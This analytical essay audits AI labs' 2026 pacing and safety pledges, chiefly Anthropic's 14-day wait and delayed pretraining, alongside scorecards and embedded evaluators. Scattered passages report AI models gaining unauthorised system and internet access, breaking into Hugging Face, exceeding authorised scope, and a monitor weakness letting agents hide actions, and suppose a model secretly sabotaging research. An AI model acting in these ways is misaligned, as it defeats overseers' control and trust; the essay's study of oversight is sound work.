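In September, Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, democratic governments and the industry would govern the pace of AI together, and the United States would seek safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed itself only to admitting the evaluators. It told investors much the same in October. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concludes from the company's share prospectus that Anthropic won't do the rest of the pacing alone, because it thinks the whole industry has to take part. Anyone who relied on the proposal and the prospectus would have expected little or no unilateral delay.

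The November essay combines recommendations with actions. Amodei outlines a law for frontier labs that would require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a waiting period before a much more capable model may help improve later ones, and limits on the pace of development. These are requests to Congress, so a coder should mark them as aspirational. He also lists steps Anthropic is already taking voluntarily, which, as Parekh notes in *AI* (2026), he calls experiments rather than permanent commitments.

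### The 14-day wait

Amodei wrote that once Anthropic has trained a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", it will wait two weeks before using the model in research on more capable successors. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) reproduces the passage. The pledge is unconditional because it doesn't depend on competitors. But it is soft, because Anthropic is adopting the wait "as an experiment" and the passage doesn't specify how long the experiment will last.

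Fourteen days is 16 to 23 percent of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require. Häggström writes that Amodei is unwilling to adopt the longer wait without guarantees from OpenAI and other competitors. Amodei has only recommended the longer wait, so Anthropic breaks no promise by not adopting it, although Häggström's description makes it sound like a conditional pledge.

Safety, alignment and security work is exempt from the wait. Tech Trenches, a critical blog, objects that Anthropic itself draws the line between this work and capabilities research. The line is hard to draw even for an honest company, since a model that finds errors in training code can make the next training run both safer and faster. Anthropic also decides which models count as advancing the frontier.

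The wait doesn't stop research, because staff can keep using older models. What it costs depends on how much faster they would have worked with the new one. If the new model makes research *s* times as fast, a wait of *W* days sets the lab back by:

*W* × (1 − 1/*s*)

Suppose the new model speeds research up by 10 percent. In 14 days without it, the lab does work that would have taken 12.7 days with it (14 / 1.1), so it ends up 1.3 days behind.

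| Effect of the new model on research | Days lost in a 14-day wait | In 60 days | In 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent faster | 1.3 | 5.5 | 8.2 |
| 50 percent faster | 4.7 | 20 | 30 |
| Twice as fast | 7 | 30 | 45 |

Staff still have the previous model, so the comparison has to be with using that model, not with working without AI. This makes the lower rows less likely today than they may seem. If AI had doubled the pace of research over four successive models, each would have raised the pace by about 19 percent, and a 14-day wait would set research back 2.2 days.

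An auditor also has to subtract any wait that testing would have imposed anyway. Anthropic recently pushed back the full internal deployment of a frontier model, according to The Straits Times, so new models evidently don't always reach all staff at once. If existing checks would have kept a model out of research for 10 days, the pledge adds only 4 days, and if they would have taken two weeks, it adds nothing. With a 4-day delay, the lab loses about 0.4 days of progress if the model speeds research up by 10 percent, and 2 days if it doubles the speed.

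The exemptions further reduce the time lost. If half of a 10 percent speed-up came from exempt work, the full 14-day wait would set the lab back about 0.6 days instead of 1.3.

Häggström gets a much larger figure, 84 days, and still finds it inadequate. He imagines six more generations of Claude before Anthropic loses control of its models, with a 14-day wait for each. He notes that this assumes no progress happens during the waits. Under the formula above, six waits would delay progress by about 8 days if each new model sped research up by 10 percent, and by 42 days if each doubled the speed.

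Lifland's more detailed model gives a result between these two. If Anthropic's 14-day wait applied throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. For a wait of 60 to 90 days, his figures are about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. He stresses that all these figures are very uncertain, and those for the longer wait rest on the generous assumption that it applies to every incremental improvement from January 2027. Anthropic has promised only an experiment, so it should not yet get credit for a wait that lasts throughout AI's takeover of AI research.

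The wait is also meant to give people time to study a new model before it helps build the next one, and none of these figures measures that benefit. Suppose a model has a hidden tendency to sabotage research, and testers need 20 days to find it. With a 14-day wait, the model would work on its successor for 6 days before anyone knew. A 60-day wait would prevent this. If testers needed only 10 days, the 14-day wait would be long enough, and it could be very valuable even if it hardly slowed the lab's progress. An auditor should ask what staff tested during the wait and whether a bad result would have extended it.

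By the cut-off, Anthropic had not completed a wait under the rule. It announced the rule on 30 November, so even a model that finished training that day would have been off limits until 14 December. Pretraining of the next model has been postponed to January, so the first important test may be months away.

### The six-week delay

Pretraining is the long and expensive stage in which a model learns its basic abilities from a very large dataset. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed the start of this stage by at least six weeks, from November to January, to strengthen the new model's security and alignment. If Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress by January, it will extend the delay. Neither the delay nor an extension depends on competitors, and only Anthropic decides when the work is good enough.

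Moving a run from November to January could delay it by anywhere from 32 days (30 November to 1 January) to 91 days (1 November to 31 January). The words "at least six weeks" raise the minimum to 42 days. At the cut-off, the run was at most 32 days late if Anthropic had originally planned it for 1 November, and only 13 days late if it had planned it for 20 November. Newspapers reported a six-week delay, but most or all of that delay had not yet happened.

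Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining start. METR's staff worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October and may have come across a schedule, but neither organisation is known to have confirmed this. A sceptic quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) thinks Anthropic missed its schedule and rebranded the delay as "heroic moral restraint". An auditor can't reject this explanation without seeing the original schedule.

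UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei acknowledges in a note to the essay that Anthropic is still doing smaller-scale research. He expects this to make up for some of the delay, though by no means all of it.

Lifland estimates that the postponement will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Researchers can use the time to improve their methods, so the run starts later but produces a better model. But Amodei calls the postponement "very substantial" because American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, a six-week postponement would be nearly half its lead.

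Both figures can be right, because a delay can erase much of a company's lead over competitors while barely changing when somebody builds a dangerous model. People worried about AI risk should care more about Lifland's figure, but Amodei's is better evidence of how much Anthropic was willing to give up.

### What the share prospectus adds

Anthropic's S-1, the registration statement it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 26 October before selling shares, is better evidence for the delay. In it, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier base model for more than a month to strengthen its protections against theft of model weights, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports. Anthropic also warned that safety measures might slow its progress relative to competitors and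 affect its revenue.

A company has strong reasons not to invent such a fact. Under American law, investors can sue over a materially false statement in a registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks selling the shares can be liable too, so they have reason to check. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* explains that SEC staff may also ask a company to substantiate its claims during the review. Anthropic first submitted its filing confidentially on 1 June and amended the public version on 2 November.

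An essay by the chief executive gets no such review. Amodei published his eleven days after the company's shares began trading, so investors could still sue over a false claim, but they would generally have to prove intent or recklessness.

Anthropic also disclosed the delay 35 days before the essay, so it didn't make up the story in November to support a call for legislation.

The filing's "more than a month" supports only about 31 of the 42 days, or roughly three quarters, and the rest depends on the essay. The filing also doesn't show that the delay had already happened. If the prospectus and the essay describe the same delay, as both Tech Trenches and Freedom Bunker assume, the original start date was in November, so by 26 October Anthropic had disclosed a decision to delay but had not yet lost any time. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* nevertheless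 begins by reporting that Anthropic had "paused training" for more than a month.

Its reasons also changed slightly. According to NDTV, the filing mentions the theft of model weights and intellectual property, while in November Amodei also cited alignment. A company has commercial reasons to protect its intellectual property, so that reason makes the delay look less like a sacrifice.

An auditor should give this disclosure more weight than the warnings around it. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* notes that companies going public have to describe their risks, and an expert quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* says very long lists are common. Investors seldom sue a company for overstating its risks. A warning that safety work "could" slow Anthropic down is therefore weak evidence that it did, whereas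 a false report of a decision to postpone training would be hard to defend.

### Anthropic's completed audit

Anthropic's history is the best guide to the baseline for the six-week delay. It held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, before either essay was published, and Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. A company that will hold back a finished model for about four months without a pacing pledge might well postpone a training run for six weeks without one. This reflects well on Anthropic but reduces the credit its pacing campaign should get for the delay.

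| | 14-day wait | Postponed pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | 60 to 90 days, if the recommendation counts in full | At least 42 days |
| Condition on rivals | None | None |
| Unconditional part | 14 days, as an experiment | At least 42 days |
| Delivered by 3 December | No completed wait | At most 32 days |
| Baseline range | 0 to 14 days of waiting for tests | 0 to 42 days of delay for commercial security, ordinary caution or slippage |
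| Additional, if Anthropic follows through | 0 to 14 days per model, worth 0 to 7 days of progress | 0 to 42 days, worth up to about 3 days of progress in Lifland's model |
| Who has verified it | No outsider is known to have done so | No outsider is known to have seen the schedule, but the prospectus supports more than a month |

The value of up to 7 days assumes that a new model at most doubles the speed of research. Both ranges for additionality include zero, so public evidence can't show that pacing pledges changed either measure. Someone with access to the November schedule and the usual testing times could probably narrow both ranges in an afternoon.

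Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 48 days apart. Another gap of that length would last until 27 December, so the pause was not yet visible in the release dates at the cut-off.

The company has also moved dozens of technical employees from capabilities teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others are following. A total of 150 would be about 3 percent of the roughly 5,300 people that thezvi finds in the prospectus. Parekh reports that they include several of the most senior capabilities leaders, whose absence may have a disproportionate effect. But a company growing this fast would have expanded its security team anyway, and an auditor would need to know whether Anthropic replaced the people who moved.

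Amodei also reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. An auditor can record this work but can't judge how much safer it made the company without knowing how serious the issues were.

### Pauses after an incident

A company that stops work after an accident is not necessarily keeping a pledge, though it may be acting responsibly. NDTV reports that Anthropic suspended some cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments after four of its models gained access to real computer systems during tests. Amodei says the six-week delay had nothing to do with any incident, so the delay and these pauses belong in separate rows.

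OpenAI's pauses mostly followed incidents. In August, after its models broke into Hugging Face, it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it was preparing to deploy. According to *Path to Astra*, it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. The pause partly fulfilled an if-then commitment, because OpenAI had found that Astra might have reached its critical threshold for cyberattacks. The two causes overlap, so an auditor can credit the commitment only with days beyond those the break-in investigation would have taken anyway.

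Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI paused again in September, after an internal model got around security controls and gained unauthorised internet access. This pause was much broader, covering training, evaluation and other uses of tools by its most capable models. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident in its additional safeguards. No pledge to slow down required this pause, but it may have been the largest sacrifice of any measure that autumn.

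OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in response to test results. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) describes a model that did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised. OpenAI had planned to release it in October. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was available by early December. Customers therefore waited at most about two months for a new flagship model. Businesses are unlikely to want an agent that exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI might have shelved the model for commercial reasons alone.

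OpenAI has also put more computing power into safety, but this is hard to compare with a delay. Its monitoring takes roughly 20 percent of the computing power used to run the models being monitored. If those models use a tenth of the company's total, monitoring takes 2 percent of the total. If the company's computing power also grows by half over the year, capabilities research can still get far more than before. An auditor should ask for the share of all computing power that went to safety before and after the change, and for the absolute amount left for capabilities work.

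### Google and Meta

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September with restricted initial access, and Argon was still in its evaluation period when thezvi wrote about Anthropic's prospectus. Restricting a release can keep a dangerous model away from careless users, but it may also be an ordinary way to test a product. Google hardly seems to have slowed down overall. Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 releases between mid-October and 18 November. It also quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick, who said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement".

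Meta's case raises the most doubt about how much pledges change. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Meta had postponed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, although Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together. He also told labs to police themselves without waiting for anyone's permission. If Meta's explanation is accurate, a lab that rejected coordinated pacing still delayed a model for safety. This suggests that labs sometimes delay models for safety without pledges, so an auditor should not assume a baseline of no delays for the other labs.

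| | OpenAI, August | OpenAI, September | GPT-6.1 Astra | Google's Argon | Meta's Muse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline | Some training paused for two weeks | Most work with its top models paused | October release shelved | Restricted first access | Launch postponed |
| Condition on rivals | None | None | None | None known | None known |
| Unconditional part | Safeguards for critical models | No pledge to pause | No pledge to delay by a set time | No pledge to delay | No pledge to delay |
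| Delivered | 14 days, and longer for the largest run | Length unclear | At most about two months until a successor | Length unclear | Length unclear |
| Baseline range | 0 to 14 days | Probably most of the pause | 0 to two months | Unknown | Unknown |
| Additional | 0 to 14 days | Probably little | 0 to two months | Unknown | Unknown |
| Main cause | Break-in, and a possible critical rating | Unauthorised internet access | Failed safety tests | Unclear | Safety and security concerns |
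| Evidence for the delay itself | OpenAI's account | OpenAI's account | Press reports and OpenAI's account | Google's announcement | Zuckerberg's account |

"Probably little" for September means that pledges probably contributed little to OpenAI's pause. The pause could still have reduced risk more than everything Anthropic announced in November. OpenAI would have had to stop and investigate under almost any policy once a model had escaped its controls, but it deserves credit for stopping so much of its work. It gets almost no credit for this in an audit of pledges, which is a reason to publish the delivered measures beside the additional ones.

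### What critics and defenders make of it

Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic kept releasing products on schedule. Opus 5.5 came out ten days after the September essay, and two more models came out ten days before the shares were listed. The blog argues that Anthropic disclosed the delay to investors as a risk before the listing, then presented it to everyone else as safety leadership afterwards. It also notes that the shares rose about 7 percent on the morning of the November essay, but a stock index was adding the company that day, so the rise is weak evidence about the delay.

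Anthropic has a fair answer to the complaint about releases, but the complaint about verification is much harder to answer. "We called for pacing, not pausing," Anthropic's head of product management for research said, according to Freedom Bunker. The September essay contained no promise to stop selling new models, so an audit shouldn't hold the company to one.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, also suspects that pacing rules would protect established labs from newcomers. In reply, UA.News cites the economist Alex Tabarrok, who says that companies usually capture their regulators slowly and out of sight, while this debate is public and most people already distrust the industry.

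But some of the lobbying did happen in private. Tech Trenches describes a draft bill that Anthropic promoted in Congress before the draft leaked in October. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and only if the model posed an imminent risk of causing over $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Six weeks after the leak, Amodei called for a government power to block any model that posed an unacceptable risk. Anthropic may have changed its mind, and after the leak it did promise to revise part of the draft. Until Anthropic supports a bill with the stronger power, an auditor should give more weight to the draft than to Amodei's call.

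Häggström objects on moral grounds. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do, so he finds a 14-day wait almost insulting. Lifland is less critical. He calls the wait "non-negligible" and likes that Anthropic is practising the technique, but he wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international deal.

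The defence is that Anthropic acted first, without any promise from its rivals, while Google was releasing one model after another. Amodei also wants a law because, he writes, "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Someone who thinks voluntary measures are inadequate can sensibly adopt one while asking for more, though Tech Trenches uses Amodei's sentence to criticise the 14-day wait.

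Amodei replies to people like Häggström that AI can be built safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. This is the largest promise in the essay and the hardest to audit. According to thezvi, Amodei doesn't explain why he believes AI can be built safely or how he would find out that he was wrong. The promise depends entirely on what Anthropic believes, not on competitors, and Amodei names no test result that would change that belief.

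## Who can check the pledges, and what their checks have found

Most of the evidence for the autumn's slowdown measures came from the labs that took them. Outsiders have checked other pledges, either by reading public documents or by working inside the companies. They can check a lab's *disclosure* (whether it has published evidence that it kept a promise), its *compliance* (whether it kept the promise) or the pledge's *effect* (its additionality, meaning whether the lab did anything it wouldn't have done without the pledge). Good disclosure is easily mistaken for good compliance, and neither shows that the pledge had an effect.

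### Scoring companies from public documents

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models, protecting model weights and watermarking AI-generated images. Nine more companies had signed by July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all sixteen companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, which gave 480 scores to assign. Two of the researchers scored everything separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 (76 percent), and the whole team settled the rest. A company got a point if its own publications up to 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. The researchers ignored leaks and news reports, so each company largely controlled its own score.

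The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, just ahead of Anthropic with 80, and Apple came last with 13. Companies did best on watermarking, averaging 92 percent, but half of the sixteen make no audio or image models, and many of those eight received points because they had nothing to watermark.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven scored zero and none got full marks. (The paper gives the average as 17 percent in its abstract and 22.9 percent in the body. The individual scores fit the lower figure.) A company that scored zero may still guard its weights, since security teams have good reasons to keep quiet and the companies never promised to publish such details. Half of the companies also scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. That is better evidence of a broken promise, because a bug bounty works only if people have heard of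 it.

A point can also be misleading, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company also did things that worked against those steps. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The study doesn't subtract a baseline for what companies would have done without the pledges. Part of the search covered anything a company had done since the beginning of 2023, so Apple could have earned points for practices up to eighteen months older than its pledge. All sixteen companies got the point for describing what their models can do, but such descriptions help sell the models anyway. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent and the next eight 45 percent, and the researchers suspect that the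 first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. If so, some of the difference would exist without the pledges. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report on their actions, for example six months after making a commitment, partly to clarify what they changed because of it.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader, and its July edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best and chose their own weights for the indicators. The institute then averaged the grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A). The table shows the overall results and three of the six areas.

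| Company | Overall | Score | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | B− | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | B− | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C− | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D− | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− | D | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D− | F |
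| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | D− | F |

(The Index also gives OpenAI a C+ in one place, but 2.28 is just below the 2.3 that a C+ requires.)

The grades mix different kinds of evidence. The information-sharing grade mostly reflects disclosure, and the safety-frameworks grade depends largely on what companies have written. The current-harms grade comes closer to measuring outcomes because it includes safety benchmarks and real incidents. A company can therefore raise its average by publishing more without becoming safer. The reviewers also received a summary of the companies' legal duties, but no one adjusted the grades to discount what the law already required. The Future of Life Institute admits that it can't verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

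Two of the ten indicators for information sharing have little to do with whether a company keeps its promises. Companies score higher on one by answering the institute's own survey, and on the other by endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several reviewers are known for worrying about advanced AI. It also quotes Mistral, which thinks the Index penalises companies that publish their models' weights and let customers add their own safety controls. Reviewers sceptical of AI's dangers would probably have given every company higher grades, so the ranking is more informative than the grades. Mistral's complaint is about the ranking, though, and would be more persuasive if the company had answered the survey.

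The reviewers noticed that conditional pledges were spreading. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause, and one reviewer blamed Anthropic's retreat for undermining safety frameworks "across the board". Anthropic's framework still got the highest grade, a B−. Readers can't tell from that grade how much the retreat lowered it, or whether any promise Anthropic kept had changed its behaviour. The evidence stops on 3 June 2026, so the grades don't cover any of the autumn's measures.

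### Anthropic's record of its own goals

Anthropic grades itself in *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of old goals from its safety roadmap. The goals are aspirational, so a missed one isn't a broken promise, but the archive is still a good test of self-reporting.

| Goal | Original target | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and start "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | Done by 2 April |
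| Write an internal report on data retention | 1 April | Done on 29 March |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July | Done by 8 July |
| Plan a test of extreme security practices | 15 May | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Build a prototype that verifies where a model's outputs come from | 30 September | Done by 30 September |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's constitution | 1 October | Retired on 19 October, partly unmet |
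| Find jailbreaks better than the bug bounty does | 1 January 2027 | Done on 6 October 2026 |

The last entry looks like a clear success. Anthropic built an automated system that searches for jailbreaks and compared it with bounties that had run between April and September. The comparison used eight questions that outsiders had tried to get past the company's classifiers, each tested against three generations of those classifiers. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 cases and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties took weeks or months.

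This is strong evidence that the system is good, but it doesn't quite establish that Anthropic met the goal. The goal covered chemical and biological weapons, but the comparison used only classifiers for biological ones. It also measured the system against only the best entry in each contest, although Anthropic had promised to match what all the participants could do together. If the participants found 40 different jailbreaks for one question and the system found a single better one, the system would win the contest but miss 40 weaknesses. The 24 contests are also weaker evidence than 24 unrelated ones would be, because the same eight questions appear three times.

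Anthropic's test was whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate". That test is loose, and Anthropic judged the result itself, though it can reply that it set the test in February and kept to it. When it announced the result, it hadn't yet published the longer account it was planning. To check the result, an outsider would need the jailbreaks, or at least the scoring rules and the number of distinct weaknesses on each side. Even a confirmed result wouldn't show that Anthropic fixed the jailbreaks, because the goal was only to find them.

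Other entries show goals changing. On 5 May, ten days before the deadline for planning the extreme-security test, Anthropic moved that deadline back by 138 days. It wanted to reassign staff to more urgent security work, which may well have been the right decision. By October it had built a prototype, not just a plan, but it had paid little attention to physical security, which the original description included. In May it had doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within a year or two, but five months later it planned to run some systems in isolated environments soon. An auditor should record both the missed deadline and the better result.

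Anthropic did worse on its goal for Claude's constitution, the public document describing how it wants its models to behave. It kept the document up to date and reported the behavioural tests it had promised. But it did less red-teaming of its safety arguments than it had intended, and it stopped routinely checking a sample of its training data against the constitution. Anthropic said it stopped because the check had found nothing that other reviews missed.

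That explanation is plausible but incomplete. A check may find nothing because the data are clean or because the check doesn't work. Anthropic could tell the difference by planting, say, 50 known violations in the sample and counting how many the check catches. The clean result would be reassuring if the check caught 48 of them, but would mean very little if it caught five.

The archive labels this goal "retired" and doesn't label any goal as missed. Anthropic still deserves credit for publishing the old wording, the dates and its reasons, because nobody could have found these problems if it had replaced the old web page with a new one.

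Some goals are almost impossible to fail because a company can meet them by saying it has decided not to act. Anthropic promised that after its report on data retention it would either publish a new goal or announce that it wouldn't, and it announced that it wouldn't. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) contains another such goal, due on 15 January 2027, which is to publish a proposal for controlling the pace of AI development or explain why the company has decided not to. A coder should count these as promises to report, whatever their titles suggest.

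### What Anthropic's reviewers may see and publish

The yearly outside review in Anthropic's policy covers procedure, not results. A Risk Report published on time with the required signatures would pass even if its conclusion were badly mistaken. The policy also doesn't commit Anthropic to publishing the review.

The external review of Risk Reports is much more thorough. Reviewers see the whole report except what Anthropic must withhold to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. They assess the reasoning, say where they disagree, and judge whether the redactions in the public version are justified. They may publish criticism but not confidential information.

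This review is compulsory in only two cases. The first is when the report covers a "highly capable" model *and* its public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. The second is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review, which may then stay private. The first rule makes some sense, because anyone can criticise a report that is public in full. But a report can also mislead through what its writers never put in, and the rule doesn't require a review in that case.

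It isn't clear whether the first half of the rule now applies, because Anthropic's November statement that it had met the threshold for automated research relied partly on models it didn't have yet. If no existing model counts as highly capable, Anthropic could still publish a heavily redacted report without an outside review.

The review may also arrive more than a month after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved the report. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier.

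Anthropic has done more than this minimum. METR reviewed the February Risk Report's section on automated research when Anthropic had not declared any model highly capable. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR received five passages withheld from the public, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR also expected Anthropic to revise the public report, so the review seems to have been more than a formality. In October, thezvi summarised another METR verdict as questioning a Risk Report's methodology but affirming that the risk was low. An auditor should report both findings in such a case, since a company can reach the right answer with a method that will fail on the next model.

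The board and the trust see every Risk Report, but normally only after the executives have approved it. The board and the trust have to approve a report only when marginal risk plays a "major role", which the policy doesn't define. Executives who want to go ahead could call the comparison with competitors a minor consideration and then need only their own approval. The trust can protect itself against this to some extent by asking for an outside review.

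Employees are a further check. Anthropic must show each unredacted report to at least 200 of them, and it promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop anyone from raising safety concerns. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance were entitled to the full text. Anthropic restricted access because some of the material is very sensitive and the company is growing. Those are fair reasons, but fewer people can now notice a misleading redaction.

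### Evaluators inside the labs

Embedded evaluators can examine things that no report mentions. METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026 to examine the system that monitors its AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and their company-issued devices stayed in the building.

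The evaluators found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide many of their actions from monitoring. A scorecard could not have shown this. Someone checking OpenAI's later promise to monitor its training runs might confirm that a monitor was running on every one and report full compliance, even if agents knew how to get around it. OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness that affected its live safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified the fixes.

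OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. The evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers four companies, handled this better by stating that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Such a statement helps readers judge how far to trust the rest of the report without revealing confidential information.

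Anthropic offered wider access, announcing on 15 October that six METR employees had company computers, office space and tools comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR may publish without prior approval, but Anthropic can ask it to remove certain kinds of information only, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may describe in general terms what it removed and say whether it agrees with the removals.

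These terms apply only to the top level of a three-level system. Evaluators at the middle level also publish freely but see less. At the lowest level, groups such as SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. An auditor who reads that "outside experts" reviewed a model should ask which level they worked at.

The most useful result so far is METR's November estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, which bears on a trigger (the threshold for automated research) rather than a promise. The estimate depended on access to unreleased models. But Anthropic redacted bottleneck analysis and forecasts, which don't fit easily into the categories the press had reported in October. The agreement may be broader than those reports suggested, or Anthropic may have stretched it. thezvi concludes that it is good that labs let evaluators in, but that they aren't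 giving them the full employee-like access they promised because they have intellectual property to hide.

Financial ties to a lab can also limit an evaluator. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. Accenture has many more staff than a small nonprofit and doesn't depend on one client to survive, so it could do the job well. But a team that found something damaging would know that its employer also sells services with Anthropic, and readers couldn't tell whether this had softened the report.

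The table sets out who can see what.

| Checker | What they see | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's yearly reviewer | Evidence about whether it followed procedures | The policy doesn't promise publication |
| External reviewers of its Risk Reports | Almost the whole report | Their own findings, without confidential information |
| Its board and trust | The report and internal feedback | The policy doesn't promise publication |
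| METR inside Anthropic | Much of what its risk teams see | Its own assessments, with limited redactions |
| METR and Redwood inside OpenAI, in the pilot | Some code, documents and staff | A summary that OpenAI could redact |

### Auditors under the accord and the law

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House, agreeing to use independent external auditors. Tom's Guide points out that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders can see, which risks they investigate and what they tell the public. An auditor under the accord could estimate additionality if allowed to read dated plans and publish freely, but one allowed only to compare a lab's practice with its written controls will do roughly what Anthropic's yearly reviewer does.

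California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but it doesn't require them to hire one. Nathan Calvin, a critic quoted by thezvi, says Anthropic's separate compliance framework for the law is weaker than its Responsible Scaling Policy and contains no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Amodei defends having two documents as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin is right, a lab could break a promise about its internal models and still pass a state inspection that checks only its compliance framework.

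The Federal Trade Commission, which has opened an inquiry into the AI labs, is the only checker that can compel companies to hand over documents. But it investigates possible violations of the law and has no particular reason to work out whether a pledge changed anything.

### What nobody can check yet

None of these checkers is known to have compared a lab's dated plan from before a pledge with what the lab later did. Labs also cannot show whether a competitor's safeguards are weaker or stronger than their own.

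Labs have good reasons to keep some information secret. The clearest case is an unfixed hole in a monitoring system, since publishing it would help attackers and perhaps the monitored models. Forecasts and research methods are harder to judge, because outsiders need them to check a trigger but competitors could use them to go faster. Labs also worry that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals, as CNA reports. But labs often keep more secret than they need to. Each indicator for protecting model weights had been publicly met by at least one of the White House signatories, so the others could probably say more than they do. A lab would also probably lose little by revealing the original start date of a training run that has already finished.

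A lab could even commit itself to a plan without revealing it. It would write down its schedule before announcing a pledge and publish a *cryptographic hash* of the file, a short code that would come out differently if anyone changed a single letter. A year later, the lab could release the file, and anyone could recompute the code and confirm that nobody had rewritten the schedule. (The file should also contain some random text. Otherwise a rival could try likely dates until one of them produced the right code.)

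A lab could still cheat by writing a deliberately slow plan, or by publishing codes for three plans and later opening only the most flattering one. An embedded evaluator could catch the first trick by comparing the plan with chip bookings and staff schedules. The lab could rule out the second by numbering its sealed plans and promising to open all of them.

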